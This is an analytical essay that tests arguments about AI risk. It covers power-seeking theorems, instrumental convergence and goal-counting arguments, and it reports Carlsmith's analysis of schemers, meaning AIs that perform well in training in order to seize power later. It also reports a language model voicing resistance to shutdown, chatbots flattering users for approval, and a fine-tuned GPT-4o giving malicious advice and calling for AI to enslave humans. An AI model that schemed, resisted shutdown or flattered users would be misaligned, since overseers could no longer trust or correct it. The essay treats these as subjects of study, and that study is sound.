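The first claim about money is obviously true, and the third is obviously false. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument weakens at the first step because an agent has several goals, and something that helps with one may be unacceptable given the others. It weakens further at the second step because wanting some of a thing doesn't mean being willing to get it by any means. Cappelen, Goldstein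 and Hawthorne make the second point about countries, arguing that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy every rival, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in those countries.

Defenders of the argument will answer that people refrain from robbing banks because they have scruples, and an AI might have none. That is true, but instrumental convergence was supposed to let us predict an AI's behavior without knowing its final goals, and now the prediction depends on those goals containing nothing that weighs against harming us.

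Calling the AI "misaligned" doesn't fill the gap in the argument either. As Thorstad points out, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument works only if the AI is badly misaligned, either because it gives humanity's disempowerment far less negative weight than it should, or because it values something else so much that the gains it could realistically make would outweigh any harm to us.

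### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt, studies an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number whenever it visits. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always acts to maximize its expected total discounted reward.

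They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state *s*, they imagine many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting at *s* would do under each, and take the average:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect when it starts at *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being at *s*, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

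Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can move to any of three permanent end states will choose the one with the highest reward, which averages 3/4. So the second agent has more power, as one would expect.

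Turner and colleagues use "most" in an unusual sense, counting the ways to distribute the same rewards among different states. Suppose a reward function assigns 9, 5, 4 and 1 to four end states, one of which is shutdown. These numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them and another state gets it in the other 18, so if each arrangement counts equally, most favor avoiding shutdown. Any other four different numbers would give the same result, so Turner and colleagues don't have to say which rewards are realistic. They prove that when one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabelled, at least as many arrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

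They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If turning left means that a ghost kills the player at once, most reward functions favour going another way, because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. This holds even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring. The researchers conclude that optimal agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

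More power does not always make an action the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3. The more powerful position leaves more options open, but going there is a detour for most goals.

The results may not fully apply to real systems, because the theorem concerns agents that always act optimally and can see the whole state of their world. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over.

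### Ten ways to sleep

In his most effective objection, Thorstad accepts the mathematics but changes the world it describes. With independent random rewards, each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best one time in four. Thorstad then replaces shutdown with ten "sleep" states. The AI can move freely among them but can never leave, and in each it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Ten of the thirteen possible end states are now sleep states, so the AI's favourite will be a sleep state about 77% of the time.

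Thorstad calls his version of this place Dreamland. By Turner and colleagues' measure, an agent choosing among the ten sleep states also has more power (10/11) than one choosing among the three waking end states (3/4), even though the sleeping agent can't affect anyone.

A defender can accept that most AIs would choose to sleep, but then people could remove the danger by building a large enough Dreamland and telling the AI about it. Alternatively, the defender can say that a sophisticated AI would notice that the sleep states hardly differ and would value them all about equally, a response for which Thorstad has considerable sympathy. Ten sleep states then count as one, and the figure returns to one in four. But the defender has now given up the method that produced the original result, because how often an AI prefers shutdown depends on which differences it cares about.

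By the same reasoning, an AI that cared only whether it was running would see no difference among the three waking states either.

| Ends available | What the AI values separately | Chance that a harmless end is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and three waking states | Every state | 1/4 |
| Ten sleep states and three waking states | Every state | 10/13 |
| Ten sleep states and three waking states | Sleep as a whole, and each waking state | 1/4 |
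| Shutdown and three waking states | Only "off" and "running" | 1/2 |

We can't count outcomes neutrally without asking what the AI cares about, which is what we wanted to find out. The real world may contain vastly more waking outcomes than ways to sleep, but we could also describe a Dreamland with as many states as we liked.

Thorstad's other main objection is to the voting. We learn about other possible agents by rearranging an agent's rewards, but this agent acts on the rewards it has. He imagines an AI that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, so it will shut itself down. Most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else, but that matters only if the AI could easily have ended up with one of them.

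He applies the point to himself. When he sees an old lady at a crossing, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are again 24 ways to rearrange the numbers, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. Nobody would conclude that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list would not have made him more likely to commit one.

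This is a good objection to treating the vote as a probability. Turner and colleagues grant part of it in a footnote, saying that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others. But Thorstad goes further, and thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude reliably that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. Perhaps it would conclude this, but it would also have to care. In an earlier, longer paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately, and insists that anyone who assumes an AI will lack the motivation must argue for it. Assuming that the AI will have the motivation also requires an argument.

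### What Gallow and Tarsney grant

Two philosophers have tried to establish what rationality alone would make an agent do. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks what it would tend to choose. He finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance and to preserve its current desires, as Bostrom expected, and also to keep its options open.

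Gallow concedes these points to the alarming argument, but doesn't think they show that an agent would seek power over people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could even reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also warns against defining power so that its usefulness is trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downsides, then every agent has a use for it, but we learn nothing about how a real agent would behave when power has downsides.

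Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks the claim has more merit. His agent moves through a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events leading to different outcomes. A randomly generated utility function gives each outcome a score, and the agent maximises expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. He assumes little about how the scores arise. No outcome gets special treatment in advance, no set of scores is ruled out, and the agent doesn't value all outcomes equally.

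Tarsney considers an agent more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes, and he considers several meanings of "wider". If one path offers everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to take it. If the first path extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will even accept some risk to do so. Survival is a natural example, because a living agent could usually get the same result as dying by doing nothing, while keeping other possibilities open.

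But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a random agent will tend to choose. A four-outcome version of his proof shows why. In situation A, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In situation B, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

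- An easily pleased agent scores one outcome 0 and the rest 1. In A it eliminates the bad outcome and expects 1. In B the bad outcome still has a probability of 1/6, so it expects only 5/6.
- An agent that is hard to please scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0. In A it can do no better than 1/3, but in B it gets 1/2.

The first agent prefers A and the second prefers B, so neither situation is simply "more powerful". To predict which situation an agent will choose, we have to know something about how it values outcomes.

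This limit matters much less if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, by which Tarsney means the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent of the kind he considers would prefer that to almost any alternative, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to sacrifice a great deal to get there. We could infer much less from instrumental convergence in a world with many strong rivals, where even the most powerful can't hope for such control. So an alarming argument that uses his results also has to show that one AI could get close to total control. Premise C makes that claim in the reconstruction of Yudkowsky and Soares.

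Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings by asking. By his definition, each has absolute power. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. He also doesn't claim that developers will produce AIs with random or nearly random goals.

He and Gallow disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that a rational agent with unknown goals has some tendency to keep possibilities open, but not that this tendency alone would lead it to overthrow humanity.

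### Would an advanced AI maximise expected utility?

Tarsney admits that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption. The usual defence is that others can exploit agents who violate it. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and less money. According to this defence, training or competition should eliminate such behaviour until only maximisers remain.

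Tarsney is sceptical of this defence and cites critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a 2025 paper by Bales, is about this question. Thorstad also cites Bales when he says that it may not be obvious that AIs will be well described as optimising goals. One fairly simple reason for doubt is that an agent with inconsistent preferences could avoid the circle by remembering what it has given up and refusing to pay to get it back.

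Even if an AI maximises expected utility, its behaviour depends largely on what it assigns utility to. An AI that cared only about never breaking a promise could count as a maximiser if its utility depended on its own conduct. Tarsney's agents assign utility to final outcomes, and he leaves open what would happen if an AI also had preferences about its own actions, such as a dislike of seeking power. Such an AI might refuse to take power even when that would help with its other goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about the AI, we should consider a dislike of power no more likely than a liking for it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. That is reasonable if we know nothing, but developers who train an AI to accept shutdown are trying to make a dislike of power more likely, and whether they succeed depends on the training.

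### Tests for a premise about every rational agent

Most of these tests apply equally to "any rational agent would seek power" and "any rational agent would be good".

- **Ask whether the premise is about what an agent could want or what it will want.** The orthogonality thesis supports only the first, so it can answer someone who says that a cruel superintelligence is impossible, but not someone who says that one is unlikely.
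- **If reflection is supposed to change the agent's goals, ask what standard it would use and why it would act on the result.** An AI that can explain why murder is wrong has shown that it understands the reasons people give.
- **Put a price on the instrumental goal.** More computing power is useful to almost any agent. It may not be worth a war, or even a week's delay.
- **Ask how much of it the agent would want.** "It would prefer not to be switched off" is a long way from "it would disempower everyone who could switch it off".
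- **Describe the options differently and count again.** If splitting one outcome into ten changes the prediction, the prediction depends on an unstated premise about what the AI cares about.
- **Ask who else is around.** A lone AI with a chance of near-total control has different incentives from one among many rivals. This also applies to reassuring claims that an AI would have to cooperate with us, which may stop being true once it no longer needs anything from us.
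- **Remove the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility over outcomes.** If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument needs evidence that real AIs will be agents of that kind.

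## Check premises that count possible goals

Thorstad's quarrel with Turner and colleagues was partly about whether shuffling an agent's rewards tells us what real agents would want. A more common argument skips the theorem and counts the goals themselves:

1. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals would lead an AI to behave in the way that training rewards.
2. Very few of these goals are the one the developers wanted.
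3. So the AI probably has one of the others.

The first two steps are plausible, but neither of them mentions probability, which appears for the first time in the conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the number of possible goals when they explain why friendly chatbots don't reassure them. In a passage quoted by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they write that many possible goals could make an AI enjoy playing a nice character in some situations, that these goals would lead to very different behaviour in others, and that most of them would end badly for us if the AI pursued them hard.

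Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about anybody. Many goals could lead a coworker to bring homemade cookies to the office, from generosity to a plot to poison everyone. Perhaps most of these goals aren't generous, but we don't conclude that the coworker is probably a poisoner.

This is a good reply to the third step. We trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison their colleagues, and a list of conceivable motives doesn't change that. But nobody knows that much about superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that developers repeatedly trained the chatbot until it said friendly things. If an office fired everyone who failed to bring cookies, the cookies would be poor evidence of generosity. Barnett and colleagues say that secret malice in an AI is implausible without specific evidence. That may be right, but it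 is also a claim about which goals training tends to produce, and the cookie example doesn't support it.

### Equal shares

The principle of indifference, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, usually connects the count to the conclusion. The principle is that if you know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, you should give them equal probabilities. Few people would object to using it when a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, which gives you a one in three chance of choosing the right door.

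For goals, the answer depends on how someone writes the list.

| The list | Chance that the AI has the wanted goal |
|---|---|
| The wanted goal and ten others | 1 in 11 |
| The wanted goal and a million others | About 1 in a million |
| "The wanted goal" and "some other goal" | 1 in 2 |

The training data, the rewards and the resulting AI are the same in every row. An author who wants a frightening number can divide "some other goal" into paperclips, staples and so on, while one who wants a comforting number can divide the wanted goal into thousands of acceptable variants, such as being helpful with a taste for short sentences or for long ones.

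The principle can also give contradictory probabilities. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover you haven't seen. You have no more reason to expect red than not-red, so red gets a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, so do black and blue. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total for mutually exclusive colours can't be more than 1. The same contradiction arises if the possibilities are that a superintelligence "wants only paperclips", "wants only staples" or "wants only to help".

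Using the most detailed list of possibilities does not guarantee that its entries are equally likely. For two tossed coins, the list "no heads, one head, two heads" should have four entries, because one head can come up in two ways. But Norton points out that we know the four entries are equally likely only because we know how people toss coins. If the two coins are in a collector's display case, the collector has very likely arranged them to show one head and one tail. Some things also have no most detailed list. A range of colours can always be split into narrower ranges, and so can a range of goals, since an AI could want paperclips of any length.

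We might then give equal probability to ranges of equal size, but the result depends on which quantity we measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread the probability evenly over side lengths, the chance that the next cube has a side shorter than half a foot is 1/2. Such a cube has faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, and the largest possible face is one square foot, so if we spread the probability evenly over face areas, the chance is 1/4. If we spread it evenly over volumes, the chance is 1/8.

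The best-known puzzle of this kind is Bertrand's paradox, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- **Pick the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if the other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
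- **Pick a random point on a radius** and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is long enough if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The chance is 1/2.
- **Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.** It has to fall within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

Bertrand thought none of the answers was wrong and that the question was badly posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examines the main attempts to repair it and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle as a general rule. If a machine drew the chords, though, the question would have a definite answer, which we could find by learning how the machine worked. Similarly, to find out how likely an AI is to have a particular goal, we would need to learn how its training process works.

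Some critics of the principle of indifference think that people who are completely ignorant should give a wide range of probabilities, or none at all. Norton similarly agrees that you shouldn't prefer one possibility to another without a reason, but argues that assigning them equal probabilities requires a further assumption.

### Are friendly goals rare however we count?

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Bertrand's paradox to superintelligence and argues that a "random goal", like a "random chord", has no definite meaning until someone describes how it is selected. One commenter replied that we may not know the right way to count, but friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any method, unless someone deliberately built very specific information into it. In the commenter's example, if an enormous neural network were filled with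 random numbers, a few of the possible fillings would produce a superintelligence, and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly.

The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, because most would produce blobs of brain. By the commenter's reasoning, we should be astonished that mice can walk. But natural selection doesn't draw DNA sequences at random, and it turned out to favour legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments like the commenter's to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, observe that hardly any work, and conclude that evolution couldn't have found the ones that do.

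The commenter is right that a kind superintelligence is very unlikely to appear by chance. But developers put a huge amount of specific information into an AI when they train it on human writing and reward some answers over others. The commenter allowed for this and offered some illustrative figures, warning that they were the first that came to mind. A random superintelligent network might have a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Starting from a network trained on text might raise the chance to about 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. In this example, the final probability depends on how well training works, and the number of possible goals has almost no effect on it.

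### Carlsmith's count of schemers

A better counting argument would count only the goals that could survive training, as Carlsmith (2023) does in *Scheming AIs*. He asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Such an AI, which he calls a schemer, is a candidate for a treacherous turn.

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins in a game. An AI that wants to collect coins in the game will score well, and so will one that wants the reward for its own sake. Both goals are quite specific. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, for all time, might also score well if it realises it is in training and expects good scores to protect its goal and give it power later. Such an AI, called a schemer, could just as well want staples or happiness. There are therefore "more" high-scoring schemers than other high-scoring AIs, so other things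 being equal, we should expect a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It works only if training is equally likely to produce each of the high-scoring AIs, but training might be biased toward one class of them. He compares this to guessing where Bob will have dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may well go to a Mexican restaurant.

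What he calls the hazy counting argument does persuade him. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer and still score well, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids them all. The number of goals still matters a little. An AI might score well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get a raise, but he gives that idea much less weight because it requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and has been through standard training on long real-world tasks. He says this number comes from his gut.

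He also explains why a huge count may not matter much. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer goals for every other goal. If each training step can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps help only if they remove schemers faster than they remove the AIs we want. If both kinds get exactly the same scores, training doesn't change the ratio.

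Carlsmith thinks schemers may be at a disadvantage because they have more to think about. They have to work out that playing along serves their goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. In a rough calculation, he imagines an AI that can do up to 10,000 sequential steps of computation and needs at least ten to decide to play along. That would use about 0.1% of its computing, though he warns that a difference this small might be indistinguishable from noise.

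### Networks that could have memorised

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think even the hazy argument is worthless. They construct a similar argument about overfitting, which happens when a network gets its training examples right without learning the pattern behind them and so fails on new ones. A network that learns the pattern has to give specific answers to new examples, whereas one that overfits can give almost any answers. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and by this argument training should produce them. In practice, training mostly produces networks that generalise, meaning they also do well on new examples.

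They illustrate this with a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The network was trained on 992 of the problems. A function that gets all 992 right could give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so the number of such functions has about 430 million digits. If training were equally likely to select any of them, the network would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts. But networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

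Some networks do well on the training examples and badly on others, and training could in principle find them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to behave this way. Their networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on the others, and were often quite close to the networks that ordinary training finds.

The first reply is that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers, which are what training adjusts, rather than functions. Many settings can compute the same function, and simple functions generally correspond to more settings than complicated ones. Someone who counts settings would therefore expect networks to generalise, but could still worry about their goals.

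Another reply, from a commenter on the essay, is that nearly every goal is compatible with training if the AI can scheme, because a schemer gives the right answers on purpose. That makes the comparison with overfitting less helpful. We can catch an overfitted network by giving it new problems, which it will fail, but a schemer would do well on them for the same reason it did well on the old ones. The success of neural networks on unfamiliar examples is strong evidence that they don't simply memorise, but much weaker evidence about why a very capable AI gives good answers. The commenter accepted that if we had other reasons to rule out scheming, counting arguments would be negligible evidence of doom.

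Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal in the sense the count requires. They think "goal" is a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, and that there is no slot inside the AI for training to fill with a goal. They think there need not be a precise answer to whether a frog wants flies or small black dots that are usually flies, and that evolution only had to make the frog behave well in the situations it was likely to meet. This is a reasonable way to think about frogs, but a superintelligence might meet situations that nobody prepared it for, where pursuing its equivalent of flies and pursuing its equivalent of dots would lead to different behaviour. We would still want to know which it would pursue.

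They conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the arguments for scheming isn't enough to support such a low number, because a claim can be true even if people have argued for it badly. They also briefly offer evidence of their own. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour completely on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns what training favours, but it can't settle the matter, since a good chatbot must also change its answer completely when someone adds the word "not" to a question.

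### Weighting goals by simplicity

The usual way to improve a count is to give simpler goals more weight. One method halves a goal's weight for every extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it, so a goal that takes *L* bits has a weight of 2^−*L*. Suppose the wanted goal takes 30 bits and has 2^20 (about a million) rivals of the same length.

| Length of each rival goal | Chance of the wanted goal |
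|---|---|
| 30 bits | About 1 in a million |
| 40 bits | 1 in 1,025 |
| 50 bits | 1 in 2 |
| 60 bits | 1,024 in 1,025 |

The number of rivals is the same in every row, and the lengths decide the answer.

Someone who expects schemers can argue that a schemer's goal could have a shorter description than an aligned goal. "Act in accordance with human values" looks complicated, while almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, so training could produce a very simple one. But the length of a description depends on the language it's written in, and Carlsmith prefers to ask how many of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) a goal would take up. Training may well favour goals that use fewer parameters, because that leaves more for other tasks.

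He thinks having a simpler goal would save very few parameters. A schemer has to understand honesty and helpfulness to fake them, so it needs parameters for those concepts anyway, and the only extra ones would be for making one of them its goal. Suppose it has 2^50 concepts. It could label each with a 50-bit string, so at one parameter per bit, aiming at a typical concept instead of the simplest would take at most 50 extra parameters out of perhaps a trillion. Even on a much more generous estimate, the saving is a millionth of the network, compared with the thousandth of its computing that he thinks a schemer might use to decide to play along. He describes the comparison as very rough.

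Simplicity arguments also lead to a prediction that looks wrong. If training strongly favoured the simplest long-term goal, and that goal were "maximise hydrogen", an AI trained entirely on collecting gold coins should end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, and even people who worry about schemers usually expect a goal with some connection to the training, such as wanting gold things for ever. But if an AI more easily adopts goals that were prominent in training, it also more easily adopts the goal the developers were rewarding.

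### What would make a count informative

We can work out the odds in a lottery by counting tickets because each ticket has the same chance of being drawn. To do the same with goals, we need a measure, which is a rule that assigns each goal a weight, and it has to be based on how training selects goals. The measure should also have yielded a prediction that could have turned out false.

There is a promising candidate measure for functions. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard, who found that a network with randomly set parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one. This finding fits what we know about networks' success on new examples. Nobody has a similarly tested measure for the goals of a highly capable AI.

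Premises that count possible goals could be tested first on small systems. In one experiment, raised in discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, researchers trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right, not to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin. The first result supports the worry that training can instil the wrong goal when two goals fit the training levels. The second is hard to explain by simply counting possible goals, since a vast number of strange strategies would also have fitted the altered levels.

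A useful measure would have given a probability for each of these results in advance. Researchers could test it by training the same AI a few hundred times from different starting points and recording how often each goal appears. If the measure's probabilities matched those frequencies in many such games, it would deserve some trust on the next one. To apply it to a superintelligence, researchers would also have to show that the measure works for an AI that understands it is being trained, which the AI in the coin game did not.

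Arguments that count possible goals to reach a reassuring conclusion have to meet the same standard. For example, someone might argue that most possible goals have nothing to do with people, so a superintelligence would probably take no interest in us. This argument also treats training as a random draw from possible goals, and it leaves out what the AI would do to us while pursuing its goal.

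## Check premises drawn from evolution and from today's AI systems

The AI in the coin game learned to run right because running right had always led to the coin. Many people want to draw lessons about superintelligence from results like that, or from what natural selection did to us. The way to test such a lesson is to identify the mechanism that produced the known result and ask whether it would also operate in a superintelligence. If a drug kills rats by blocking an enzyme that we also have, that is evidence that it could harm us. If we don't have the enzyme, the rats' deaths are very weak evidence, although the drug might still harm us in some other way.

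### Squirrels, sugar and ice cream

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins its comparison with evolution by describing squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts because it has an urge to hide nuts. It probably doesn't know that winter is coming, let alone that surviving the winter will let it pass on its genes. Natural selection could in principle have produced a squirrel that wanted descendants and stored food as part of a plan to have them. But such planning takes a sophisticated brain, and the squirrel's ancestors had to survive the winter before they had one.

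Human appetites have a similar history. Sweet food was usually nourishing, so our ancestors evolved a liking for sweetness, which was much easier for evolution to produce than an understanding of nutrition. Then people invented ice cream, and sweetness became a less reliable sign of nourishment. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI similar urges, which will match what its developers want only until the AI is powerful enough to satisfy those urges in new ways.

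*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the analogy clearly before rejecting it. When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm edits an inner one, the player. Similarly, natural selection edited the human brain through the genome. A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, defends the comparison because evolution is our only example of an outer process that produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but we can't infer from one example how often the same thing would happen.

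Some of the mechanism clearly carries over to AI. Training, like natural selection, rewards behaviour whatever the motive behind it, and a superintelligence would have many new ways to satisfy its urges. But squirrels ended up with a substitute for the real target because they couldn't understand the target, and it is doubtful that this applies to AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that a language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, and so needs to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness very early. It therefore already has the concept of helpfulness when a company trains it to be helpful.

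Yudkowsky and Soares's answer relies on a different mechanism. The training data doesn't distinguish between doing what is good for users and doing what makes them press the thumbs-up button. They think chatbots flatter people because the chatbots learned to do what gets a thumbs-up. This argument is stronger than the one about squirrels, and it doesn't depend on evolution. One contributor to *natural selection vs gradient descent* also says that anyone who dislikes the evolutionary example can use others to show that rewarding an AI for something doesn't necessarily make it want that thing.

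Evolution shows that a mind can end up with goals other than the one its training selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they say a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", no matter how people train it.

### What fits in a genome

Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on genes. A genome holds far less information than a brain, and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, instead adjusts every parameter in the network, based on whether a slightly different value would have given a better result. On this view, evolution is like an engineer who writes a learning program and lets the program train the network. Odd habits in that network would be unsurprising, but they would be little evidence of what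 happens when the engineer trains a network directly. Pope adds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the learners evolution produces keep dying, while AI developers put their computing power into training one big model.

Ice cream fits the objection rather well. Genes make sugar and fat rewarding, but a child learns to want ice cream by eating it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way and argue that it makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the human genome at about 750 megabytes and say natural selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Our ancestors did better when others saw them as good friends. A few genes can't encode everything needed to fake friendship, so it was simpler for natural selection to produce people who really cared about their friends. Gradient descent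 can store a huge number of conversational patterns, enough that an AI could learn to sound like a friend without being one.

This reply also weakens the analogy with evolution. If evolution and gradient descent differ so much that the same environment would produce different motives, then our taste for ice cream is poorer evidence of what gradient descent will produce. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that an AI won't turn out like us, but they have less reason to say that it will go wrong in the way we did.

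Barnett and colleagues' argument also has a gap. Adjusting every parameter gives developers close control over what an AI does in the situations it trains on, but the question is what it will do in other situations. That depends on whether gradient descent tends to produce general traits or a large collection of separate patterns, which experiments can help to determine.

### Learning like a child

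Barnett and colleagues think human learning is a better comparison, because it changes the connections in the brain that determine behaviour. If a person grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest, they say, we can predict very reliably that this person will think so too.

Children readily pick up the norms of the people around them. A cat in the same household does not, so exposure alone isn't enough. For the analogy to work, an AI needs something that does the job of this human readiness. Its training on human writing is the obvious candidate, since it teaches the AI to continue a text as a person would. The two sides disagree about whether the AI then holds the norm or merely predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that you don't have to be drunk to predict what drunk people will say. Even people don't always follow the norms they learn. Medieval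 merchants who had learned to condemn usury found ways to charge interest under other names.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman instead compares gradient descent to evolution, and human learning to in-context learning, which is what a model learns from the text it is given while it runs. A commenter on *natural selection vs gradient descent* says evolution might be the better analogy for future systems if they do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

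The right comparison therefore depends on when a superintelligence would acquire its values. If its developers' training shapes them directly, human learning is the closer comparison. If the AI forms many of its values later, as it works and learns by itself, evolution is closer, because the original training influences those values only indirectly, much as our genes influence ours.

Some critics compare AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. A breeder watches the animals and changes what to select for, and developers can likewise test an AI and retrain it. This works as long as the breeder can tell a tame animal from one that only seems tame.

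### No natural selection, no will to dominate?

The same test applies to a reassuring argument. An alien that evolved by natural selection might want to dominate us, as *The Selfish Machine* observes, but language models didn't evolve that way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* emphasizes this difference. Organisms must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die, so evolution gave them a drive to survive and compete for resources. A language model produces outputs for other people and gets its goals from their prompts, so on this argument it lacks the motivation behind the frightening scenarios.

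That removes one reason to expect an AI to want power, but there are others. An AI might protect itself to finish a task. It might also imitate people who want to live, and there is some evidence of this. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes earlier work by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced particular outputs of a language model. In one output, an AI assistant said it didn't want to be shut down. One of the documents that most influenced that output was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

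### Teaching a model to write bad code

Experiments on today's models have an advantage over these analogies because researchers can change one thing and observe the effect. To judge what a result tells us about a superintelligence, we need to know which hypotheses about its values the result helps us choose between, and what would have to stay the same for the result to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that lessons from current models may not apply to later ones, since an AI might modify itself or a new method might replace the present ones. This warning applies equally to the bad behaviour they cite as evidence for their own view.

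In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by giving the finished model further training on a narrow set of examples, in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. Its answers included malicious advice, deception and calls for AI to enslave humans.

The assistant's reason for writing the code mattered. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same 6,000 code examples as material for a security course.

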